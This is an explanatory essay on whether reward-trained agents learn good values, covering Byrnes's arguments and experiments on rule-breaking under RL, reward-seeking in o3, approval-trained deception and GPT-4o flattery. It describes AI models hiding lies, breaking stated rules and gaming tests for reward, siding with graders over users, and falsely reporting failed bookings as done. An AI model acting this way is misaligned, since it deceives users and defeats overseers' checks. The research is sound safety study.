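An agent could earn reward by being kind for years and never come to value kindness. Byrnes illustrates this with Ahmed, who stands in a queue and gets ice cream. An observer without social drives learns that queuing leads to ice cream, and will queue if they want some. Most people also want to fit in, so seeing what Ahmed does makes them feel slightly that they ought to do the same. The agent in the proposal has no such drive, so it would use its knowledge of what people want and feel for its own ends, as a hunter uses knowledge of deer.

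Byrnes argues that today's language models are different because they begin by imitating human text. A model that learns to predict what a considerate person would write next also learns to write it, whereas a robot can predict its owner's movements without making them. Byrnes therefore accepts friendly behaviour as some evidence of good tendencies in current language models, but would not in an agent that learned almost entirely from reward.

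Byrnes concludes from this that a powerful agent of the second kind that seems nice is almost certainly pretending. The argument gives reasons why a capable agent could benefit from pretending, but it does not establish this conclusion, because trained agents do not always pursue their reward, as the CoinRun experiments showed. Byrnes replies to a similar doubt that an agent can be dangerous without thinking about reward, because it may have learned that ruthless behaviour is the right way to act. Whether it learns this depends on how often ruthlessness succeeds in training, which nobody can know for an agent that does not yet exist.

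### The replies

In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver responds that correction would come in time. In a well-known thought experiment, a machine told to make paperclips turns the whole world into them. Silver suggests that a system attentive to human distress would change course "the moment it starts to create too many paperclips". The chapter makes the same argument and compares it with the way people revise the goals they set each other. The argument assumes that the agent does not interfere with the distress signals.

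Both assumptions are reasonable for harm that grows slowly and visibly. An owner whom the robot wakes at five every morning will soon complain, and the robot will be no better at resisting correction than it was the day before. The assumptions are much weaker for hidden or sudden harm. The owner who sleeps well because of a sedative shows no distress until the side effects appear. Silver says in the same answer that this problem needs an enormous amount of research, and the chapter includes the caveat that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

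Sutton replied to the post on X within a day, and Byrnes answered in a thread there. Sutton's broader position rejects some of the assumptions behind the objection, including that AIs should be expected to be indifferent to people by default. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asks whether the threat is a property of AIs or something people project onto them, and points out that "They don't even exist yet." Byrnes responds that the chapter itself uses reasoning about future agents' algorithms to predict their abilities, and that the same method can predict their motives.

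Sutton also questions the aim. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued at a 2023 event that granting autonomy to advanced AI agents may one day be desirable and even necessary. If so, an agent that stops serving its users has not necessarily failed. But the chapter's standard is that users can reliably steer an AI towards whatever behaviour they want, and a defence of AI autonomy cannot show that the proposed reward would meet it.

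A commenter on Byrnes's post argues that reward hacking would prevent such agents from becoming very capable. An AI agent rewarded for research papers that look good will learn to write convincing papers whose ideas don't work, and progress will stall until somebody fixes the reward. The game-playing system AlphaZero avoided this problem because the rules of chess and Go leave no room for cheating. The commenter therefore rejects Byrnes's premise that developers can keep building more powerful and profitable agents without solving the problem. If the commenter is right, the tools that make agents useful will also help make them safe.

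Byrnes replies that developers could give a person a reward button and tell them to press it only when they are sure of the result. An agent told to earn a billion dollars would get its reward after the money had arrived and a waiting period had passed. The person would not need to understand how the agent did it, just as people can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. This would work until the agent could seize the button. Byrnes adds that it would not work for AI safety research, because experts have disagreed for years about which arguments are correct. The commenter thinks checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one, and they did not resolve the disagreement.

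Today's coding agents fit neither position perfectly. They are useful even though nearly all of them search for leaked answers, so developers did not have to solve reward hacking completely first. But the industry's demand for training tasks that resist reward hacking shows that the commercial pressure the commenter expects exists, though it is strongest for failures that customers notice. Another commenter argues that the danger depends on when the repairs stop working. If they fail before AI can automate AI research, developers will have to invest in better ones. If they last until well after that point, AI may have time to help with safety. The danger is that they fail in between, when AI can speed up the development of more powerful systems but people cannot trust its work on safety.

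### How a few drives could produce social values

Byrnes believes a safe reward function probably exists, because some very capable people are also kind. On this view, the human brain runs a form of reinforcement learning. Its reward function consists of innate drives, which make pain bad, food good when a person is hungry, and the approval of others pleasant. Everything else a person values comes from experience. Neuroscientists disagree about how well reinforcement learning describes the brain.

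In 2022 Alex Turner, who led the power-seeking work described in the previous section, argued that the genome cannot specify most human values directly. Genes can help to build a detector for a bitter taste, because the nerves from the tongue enter the brain in a predictable place. But a concept such as "death" or "family" forms during a person's life, in a network whose details differ from one brain to the next, so the genome has no fixed location to which it could attach a reward. If he is right, evolution faced a version of the pointers problem, and the values that genes cannot specify must come from simple rewards and learning. Turner argued only about what seems feasible for a genome and did not identify the mechanism that evolution used.

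Experience can also lead people away from what their innate rewards favour. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug even though taking it would be highly rewarding. Byrnes explains that they judge the plan by their current values, which the drug has not yet changed. Some even take medicine that blocks the drug's effect, which protects what they care about. The risk for someone designing an agent's reward function is that the agent may similarly come to want something the function does not favour, and then protect that from its designer.

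### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* (December 2025) proposes a mechanism for human compassion. Most rewards in AI depend only on what an agent does and what happens in the world, and Byrnes calls these *behaviorist*. Such a reward can punish a lie only if somebody detects it. For example, an agent might gain 1 point from each lie and lose 5 points whenever people catch one. If they catch one lie in ten, the agent gains 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points per lie on average. It can raise this to almost 1 by lying more carefully, so training may teach it to hide its lies rather than to stop lying.

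A *non-behaviorist* reward also depends on what is happening inside the agent. A person who remembers hurting a friend may feel bad even if nobody will ever find out. Curiosity rewards are a simple case in AI, since they depend on the agent's own prediction errors. Byrnes suspects that the human drives behind compassion, pride and norm-following work this way.

A fear of spiders shows why brains might need such rewards. The genome can build a crude detector for a large spider in view, but not for one that has crawled behind the sofa, because nothing in the person's senses marks that situation. If only seeing the spider felt bad, a person could end the discomfort by closing their eyes. Byrnes suggests that the brain learns which thoughts occur when a spider is visible, and then produces real discomfort whenever those thoughts recur.

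For compassion, the process would have several steps. Innate circuits detect other people from faces, voices and touch. While a person is present, another part of the brain learns which thoughts go with the feelings these circuits produce. When nobody is there, it stops learning but continues to respond to thoughts, so that thinking of a distant friend in pain is unpleasant straight away. A simplified version of the learning rule is

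p ← p + αd(v − p)

Here p is the feeling that the thought produces, v is the signal from the innate circuits, and α is the learning rate. The switch d is 1 when another person is present and 0 otherwise. Suppose the thought of a friend in pain starts with p at −1, and α is 0.1. If learning continued while the friend was away, v would be 0, and after twenty such thoughts the feeling would fade to −0.12. The switch stops learning during that time, so the feeling stays at −1.

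Byrnes uses this to explain why most people would refuse to destroy a planet of peaceful aliens in exchange for a cup of tea, even if nobody would ever know. The thought of the aliens suffering feels bad because it is similar enough to the thought of humans suffering. This holds even though people have never met an alien, and the aliens might not have faces or voices that the innate circuits could detect.

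Nearly all of this is conjecture. Byrnes writes that nobody knows how this part of the brain's reward function works, and no one has built an agent that acquires compassion from it. To copy it, an engineer would have to find the patterns in an artificial network that represent a suffering person, and keep training from teaching the network to hide them. Human compassion is also unreliable. Byrnes cites the European conquest of the Americas as an example of what a stronger party may do when cooperating is not the most profitable option. The conquerors presumably had ordinary human drives, so copying those drives would not be enough to protect people from a much more powerful agent.

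### Other ideas for designing rewards

Byrnes also discusses rewards that make an agent care about how it reaches a result. An agent could score each plan both on the number of paperclips it produces and on whether people remain in control throughout. A score based only on the final state cannot express the second condition. A robot could lock its owner out for a week, redecorate, and hand back the keys, and the final state would still be a beautiful flat with the owner in charge. Byrnes compares the second condition to pride, which rewards people while they act in a way they admire. The difficulty is getting a trained agent to recognise what "in control" means.

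Another option is to stop updating the agent's values before they fit the reward function too closely. An agent that has learned to help its user, but has not yet discovered that threats produce better ratings, might be safer if its values stopped changing. Byrnes considers stopping all such updates at a fixed time too crude. The agent's values would depend heavily on what it happened to experience before then, and it might extend them badly to new situations. The human switch for compassion applies the same idea more selectively, pausing learning only when the innate circuits provide no evidence.

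A commenter on *Reward Function Design* proposes making agents averse to risk, with a utility of the form

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is what the agent gains and α sets how strongly it avoids risk. With α at 1, a certain gain of 2 has a utility of 0.86, while an even chance of gaining a thousand or nothing has a utility of 0.5. Such an agent would rather accept a modest payment for honest work than gamble on taking over. The commenter claims that this makes reward hacking trivial to prevent, but the formula cannot correct a faulty measurement. It increases with w, so if the paint shaker reliably earns more than the walk, the agent will still choose the paint shaker.

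### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver and Sutton are now trying to build such agents at separate companies. In June 2026, Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). In September it added six people it calls cofounders. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, who will run reinforcement learning there, has used AI to discover new learning algorithms. Kahn takes this as a sign that the company will try to automate part of its own research.

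Ineffable Intelligence has released no paper, demonstration or benchmark result, according to FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*. So outsiders cannot tell whether its agents use the two-level scheme or what they are rewarded for. FutureSearch forecasts that the first public result will come around November 2027 and gives a 51 per cent chance that the first headline result will come from games or simulated environments. The company has advertised for a "Simulated Universes Engineer".

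Simulation could weaken two of the safety benefits that Silver and Sutton describe. They expect real-world experience to slow any rapid self-improvement because drug trials, for example, take time, but simulated experience can run much faster. They also expect agents to notice human concern and adjust, but an agent trained in a simulation without people would encounter no such concern. Any simulated people would react as their programmers thought real people would. Silver and Sutton acknowledge other risks, including fewer chances for people to intervene when agents act over long periods, and systems that are harder to interpret because they do not think in human terms.

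Sutton founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, a former student. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, they argue that the world is far too complex for any agent to learn in advance, so agents have to keep learning while in use. Javed says that if developers could "remove the humans from the loop", agents could learn any task from their own experience. He means removing people from preparing the training data, which would not by itself remove them from decisions about goals. Sutton says on the podcast that an intelligent assistant "has to know what you want".

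In Sutton's plan for such an agent, called the Oak architecture, the agent would set some of its own goals. Uzwyshyn describes how it would build features from its experience, turn them into subtasks, learn behaviours that achieve the subtasks, and plan using models of the consequences. A household robot might decide to practise opening cupboards because this has often been useful. It would need to drop such subtasks when they stop serving its main reward. That main reward would still have to come from somewhere else, because inventing useful subtasks doesn't teach the robot what its owner wants.

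Continual learning would let an assistant adapt when its user's wishes change, which a model with fixed weights cannot do without retraining. It would also make safety tests go out of date, because the weights would keep changing after each test. Between tests, the user's occasional ratings may be the only human check on what the assistant has learned.

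## What experiments on language-model agents show when task reward dominates

Ineffable Intelligence has published no results, so the closest evidence about agents trained mainly on reward comes from language models. These models first learn to predict human text, and many then go through long training in which programs score their work and people rate little or none of it. Experiments on them can therefore show how well a small amount of human guidance, such as a rule in the instructions, holds up against a much larger amount of reward.

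### Training with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on results that a program can check, without a model of human preferences. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists unit tests for code and exact matches for mathematical answers among these checks.

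According to *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026), developers now use more computing power, on balance, for RL than for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from web text. Training models to act as agents involves about a million environments. The model Beam made more than 100 million attempts at tasks during four weeks of RL, so fifty human answers would amount to less than one for every two million attempts.

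A common training algorithm is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward rᵢ with the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Attempts with a positive Aᵢ become more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely. If every attempt earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group.

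Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model to produce whatever is rewarded, which may leave out things people care about. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. In a test of factual questions, Tu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1, which had much more RL training, left 81. R1 was more accurate on the questions both attempted (34.6 against 27.5 per cent), but its accuracy on the additional questions it answered was modest. In a smaller family of models, training on examples of reasoning reduced unanswered questions about as much as RL did, so RL is not the only possible cause.

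### When breaking a stated rule earns more

A developer can write a rule into the instructions even if the reward ignores it. To test whether the rule survives training, Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks that an agent could complete within the rules but where

best reward within the rules < best reward outside them

Shen verified this for each task by running example solutions through the agent's own tools and calculating the most that any rule-abiding solution could earn.

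In the API task, the agent completes jobs using its own computer and requests to an outside service. The instructions limit the number of requests, but the service also answers requests over the limit. The extra requests let the agent finish more jobs, so the reward measures useful work correctly and omits only the fact that the agent wasn't allowed to make them. In the Validation task, the agent repairs software and publishes a report as evidence that the software works. The reward depends on the report, so the agent can also raise the reward by changing the tests or submitting an old report.

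Shen used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-4B, a language model of about four billion parameters. Every task's instructions stated the rules. Before training, the model broke the rules and earned more than any rule-abiding attempt could in one of 48 attempts at the Validation task. After training on task reward alone, it did so in all 48. Even with wider permissions, the amount of real repair fell from 0.93 to 0.21, where 1 is a complete repair. On nine API tasks, the trained model broke the limit in 32 of 36 attempts, while the untrained model had broken it in none of 36.

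For example, suppose six of eight attempts keep to the limit and earn a reward of 0.6 each, while the other two break it and earn 0.9 each. The average is 0.675. The two violations are 0.225 above it, so training makes them more likely. The other six are 0.075 below it, so training makes them less likely, even though they followed the instructions.

Shen also mixed these conflict tasks with ordinary versions in which the agent had permission to use more requests. After the same amount of training, a model with conflicts in a quarter of its tasks broke the API limit profitably in 18.8 per cent of test attempts, compared with 81.3 per cent for a model trained only on conflict tasks. But after 128 updates, the first model's rate had reached 97.9 per cent. That run contained 2,048 attempts, so about 500 attempts at conflict tasks were enough to produce this rate.

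The ordinary tasks probably did little to keep the agent following the rule because they never rewarded it for doing so. An agent that makes every useful request and ignores the limit earns the maximum reward in both kinds of task. A developer could also miss the problem, because by the end of this run the model completed all the work in the API tasks where it had permission.

### A penalty for violations

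Shen's remedy was to subtract a fixed penalty λ (lambda) from the reward of any attempt that broke a rule at any point:

reward = task reward − λ, if the attempt broke a rule
reward = task reward, otherwise

Keeping the rules is the best strategy exactly when

λ > best reward outside the rules − best reward within them

If the best violation scores 0.9 and the best compliant run scores 0.6, the penalty must exceed 0.3 for the violation to score lower. A penalty of 0.2 still leaves the violation ahead at 0.7. Shen used a penalty of 1, which reduces the violation's score to −0.1. The average score in the group of eight then falls to 0.425, so training makes the six compliant attempts more likely and the two violations less likely.

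This calculation assumes that the program catches every violation, as Shen's did by checking the full record of each attempt. If it caught only a fraction q, the average penalty per violation would be qλ. With a gap of 0.3 and a λ of 1, the program would have to catch more than 30 per cent of violations for the average penalty to exceed the gap.

The table compares the untrained model with models trained with and without the penalty on API tasks. Each figure is based on 48 attempts, and a work score of 1 means the agent did all the available work.

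| Result | Untrained | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Broke the limit profitably | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Completed the task within the limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done under the strict limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done with a higher limit | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

With the penalty, the model adjusted its requests to the limit rather than just making fewer of them. In one pair of tasks that differed only in the limit, it made 9 requests under the strict limit and 17 under the higher one, where it finished all the work without a violation.

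Shen then tested the models on 32 unseen tasks in which the rules changed partway through. For example, the owner might revise a testing rule after the agent's report had passed, so that the agent needed a new report before it could publish. *Safe completion*, finishing the task without breaking a rule, rose from 53.1 per cent with task reward alone to 89.1 per cent with the penalty. The untrained model scored 67.2 per cent, so part of this difference arose because training on task reward alone had lowered safe completion. On tasks that also changed the agent's permission to use an outside service, the penalty raised safe completion only from 45.3 to 56.3 per cent.

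People still had to define the violations. They had to decide that requests through a second account count towards the same limit, that changing the software makes an old report invalid, and that an early violation still counts after the agent has corrected it. Shen turned these decisions into programs that could check thousands of attempts, so the agent needed no human ratings during training. A household robot could get a similar penalty for entering the nursery while the baby sleeps, but only if its designer thought of that rule and had a reliable way to detect a sleeping baby. The instructions for the unseen tasks also stated the rules, so the results show that the model learned to follow written rules, not that it could infer unwritten ones.

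The penalty worked less well on a model that had already learned to break the rules. Shen continued training such a model with and without the penalty, and it broke the API limit in 34 of 48 attempts with the penalty and 44 of 48 without it. Part of the reason may be that GRPO compares attempts only within a group. If all eight attempts in a group break the rule, the penalty lowers every reward and the average by the same amount, so it has no effect. When 92 per cent of attempts are violations, about half of the groups consist entirely of violations. This problem can arise without any planning by the agent, whereas Byrnes's objection concerned agents that plan around correction.

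Shen used a small model and simple rules. Stronger models may start out more careful, and Shen did not test whether the harmful effect of task reward grows or shrinks with model size.

A small share of training data can also have a good effect. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) compares a model trained entirely on standard RL data with one that used the same amount of computing power but received 5 per cent of its data from tasks designed to reinforce beneficial traits. The mixture raised the score on a test of those traits from 0.406 to 0.607, and the model also did better across alignment tests that other researchers had built. For example, it was less deceptive when using tools, although the training had not targeted this. But 5 per cent of a run with 100 million attempts would be five million attempts, which is far less sparse than fifty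 answers.

### Measuring whether a model sides with its grader

A model that keeps its promises during training may do so because its developers want honesty or because it expects the grader, the program that scores its work, to reward honesty. Both reasons lead to the same behaviour until what the grader rewards differs from what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) creates such differences by changing what a model believes, and defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

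They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer the opposite. For the other, they reversed these preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. The basic measure is

gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when the users prefer it

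Suppose the style is a compact way of building lists. If a copy uses it 70 per cent of the time when the grader prefers it and 20 per cent when the users prefer it, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that uses the style more often when the users prefer it would have a negative gap.

An earlier version of the method changed the model's beliefs about only one party and failed. A model that learned that the grader liked compact lists could conclude that users liked them too, and write them to please the users. Højmark and colleagues also avoided stating the grader's preference in the instructions, because a capable model might recognise a test and do what it thought the testers wanted.

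To check the method, researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the users, and one to please the developer's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version had been trained to please.

The researchers then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of an RL run that had no safety training. Averaged over 14 programming tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or leadership. Results changed comparatively little during training when the conflict was between users and leadership, or between either of them and an invented European law. RL therefore seems to have increased the grader's influence in particular, not just the model's responsiveness to whatever it had read.

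In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader rewarded. When the late version believed the grader rewarded honesty, it was more honest than the early one, even though it also believed its developers preferred it to finish the task. A developer who tested it only under those conditions would have seen honesty improve.

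Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. It raised gpt-oss-120b's average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results apply to programming tasks and to versions of o3 that OpenAI had not given safety training. The trend varied between tests, and the invented documents may have differed in ways the researchers did not notice. But some of the model's written reasoning supports their interpretation. In one example, which they chose for its clarity, a user asked for an odd number while other text in the conversation indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model explicitly decided to ignore the user.

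### How training spreads traits that nobody rewarded

No one set out to train o3 to side with its grader. To explain how such a trait can spread, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the *Price equation* from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in the average trait = Cov(w, s) / average of w

Here s is 1 if an attempt shows the trait and 0 otherwise, and w is the factor by which training multiplies the probability of that attempt. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when attempts with the trait tend to have a higher w.

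Suppose a model looks for the grading program in 30 per cent of its attempts, and succeeds in 80 per cent of those and 40 per cent of the others. If each update multiplies the probability of each successful attempt by 1.2 and of each failed one by 0.8, the average multiplier w is 1.12 for attempts with the trait (looking for the grading program) and 0.96 for the rest. The overall average is 1.008 and the covariance between w and the trait is 0.0336, so the trait's share rises by 0.0336/1.008, from 30 to 33.3 per cent. After ten such updates it would reach about two-thirds.

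A trait can spread even if it doesn't cause the success. If the model happens to write more cheerfully when it solves a problem, cheerfulness will spread. In a simple simulation with a fixed reward function, *Trait Hitchhiking* varied only how a trait was related to reward. Traits became more common when they correlated with high reward and rarer when they correlated with low reward.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework for measuring how much each training pressure makes a trait more or less common. Ideally, researchers could then remove the pressure responsible. The team tested the framework on several models and training methods.

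More diverse RL may also make reward-seeking more likely to emerge, a hypothesis that came from a toy model in *Physics of RL*. Suppose a run has 1,000 updates. If they all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there gets 1,000 chances to be reinforced, and so does the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. If the updates are split evenly among 100 environments, each local trick gets ten chances, while the general strategy still gets 1,000.

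In the toy model, reward-seeking could come to dominate even when it started out very rare, if training was varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplied the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

If the hypothesis is right, it complicates a standard remedy for goal misgeneralisation, which is to make training more varied. Placing the coins in varied locations in CoinRun stopped the agent from learning to run to the right, because doing so no longer earned the reward. Variety cannot expose a reward-seeking model this way, because working out what the grader rewards succeeds in every environment. The o3 results fit the hypothesis but do not test it, since Højmark and colleagues compared stages of a single run and did not vary the diversity of training. A direct test would train identical models for equally long on few and many environments, then measure the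 gap in each.

### When users' approval is the reward

In all these experiments a program supplied most of the reward, but developers can also train a model on whether users liked its answers. In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive. For example, a booking assistant learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when it had failed.

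Such behaviour appeared even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users were open to manipulation. The models learned to recognise those users and behaved normally with everyone else. Training can favour this targeting. Suppose manipulation raises the rating by 0.5 with a vulnerable user and lowers it by 0.3 with anyone else. Manipulating everyone would lower the average rating by 0.284, but manipulating only the vulnerable 2 per cent would raise it by 0.01. Adding safety training and having another model screen the training data helped in some cases but made the manipulation subtler in others.

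A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update had done well in automated tests and user trials. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test specifically for flattery and released the update anyway.

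Even a minor reward can change which answer scores higher. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.7 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up a tenth of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.68 to 0.63. If it makes up three-tenths, the flattering answer does, by 0.69 to 0.64. OpenAI has not shown how much each of its changes contributed, so the episode is weaker evidence about causes than a controlled experiment. The episode does show that the usual measures of user satisfaction can fail to reveal this kind of problem.

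More ratings do not help if most of the raters share a bias. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that receives feedback from several evaluators. Evaluator m reports

feedback from m = true reward + bias of m + random noise

Averaging feedback across evaluators reduces random noise but doesn't remove a bias they share. Some evaluators are *sycophantic*, approving of whatever the agent already tends to do, and others reward shortcuts. Suppose the right action is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, but four out of five evaluators report the reverse. The average feedback is then 0.2 for the right action and 0.8 for the wrong one. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that any algorithm that efficiently learns to maximise such feedback will keep losing true reward at a steady rate. In this example, the loss approaches one point per step. Methods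 that identify unreliable evaluators by comparing them with the majority also fail, because the majority is wrong.

Their remedy uses a few reliable checks, which they call *axioms*, such as a known fact or a firm safety rule. The agent does not learn its task from these checks. It uses them only to decide which evaluators to trust. After each check, it multiplies an evaluator's weight by

e^(−η × error)

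where the error is the difference between the evaluator's feedback and the result of the check, and η (eta) sets how quickly trust changes. The agent then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

In the example, each biased evaluator has an error of 1 and the truthful one has an error of 0. With η at 0.5, the biased evaluators' share of the weight falls from 80 to 47 per cent after three checks and to less than 3 per cent after ten. So a few reliable answers can correct a very large number of unreliable ones, and fifty would be more than enough in this example.

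The method requires at least one truthful evaluator, and truthful evaluators must agree with the checks noticeably more often than biased ones do. If a robot's owner is its only evaluator, the owner's weight is always 1 after rescaling. If the owner never looks under the sofa, a check could reveal the mistake, but the robot would have to learn from the check itself instead of using it only to choose between evaluators.

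### What the experiments varied, and what they leave untested

These results come from different kinds of comparison, so they support different conclusions.

| Source | What differed between the compared cases | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Shen | The share of tasks with a conflict, and whether violations carried a penalty | The starting model and the written rules |
| *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* | Whether 5 per cent of the data reinforced beneficial traits | The starting model and the computing power |
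| Højmark and colleagues | Beliefs about the grader, and the amount of RL | The tasks and the method of changing beliefs |
| Williams and colleagues | The kind of simulated user, and the safeguards | Approval as the reward |
| Ghasemi and Crowley | How the agent combined feedback | A biased majority of evaluators |

Shen's comparisons show most directly that the reward caused the violations, because the models started out identical. Højmark and colleagues' comparison of the two beliefs shows that beliefs about the grader influence behaviour, but the difference between early and late versions of o3 could reflect anything that changed during the run, including greater skill. OpenAI's account concerns a single release in which several things changed at once.

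None of these experiments tests an agent that has learned without human text. All the trained models had learned from vast amounts of human writing before RL began. Even DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which went through RL without first imitating worked examples, started from a model pre-trained on web text, according to Lambert's description of the standard training stages. Ghasemi and Crowley's theory doesn't require a language model, but it doesn't show what an agent would learn without human text.

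That background could make a model safer or more dangerous. Shen's model could understand a limit on requests before being penalized for exceeding one, which probably helped it follow new rules. A robot without language would have to learn each limit from penalties or people's reactions. But o3 could read about graders and reason about what they reward. Such a robot might never form the idea of a grader, although it could still discover that covering a camera raises its reward.

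The method of Højmark and colleagues would not work on such a robot, because the robot cannot acquire beliefs from invented documents. Researchers could instead train it with two visible signals that nearly always agree, such as a green light for the behaviour the reward favours and a gesture for what the owner wants. They could then make the signals conflict and see which one the robot follows. Repeating the test with a robot built on a language model, trained in the same rooms with the same rewards, would begin to show how much difference training on human text makes.
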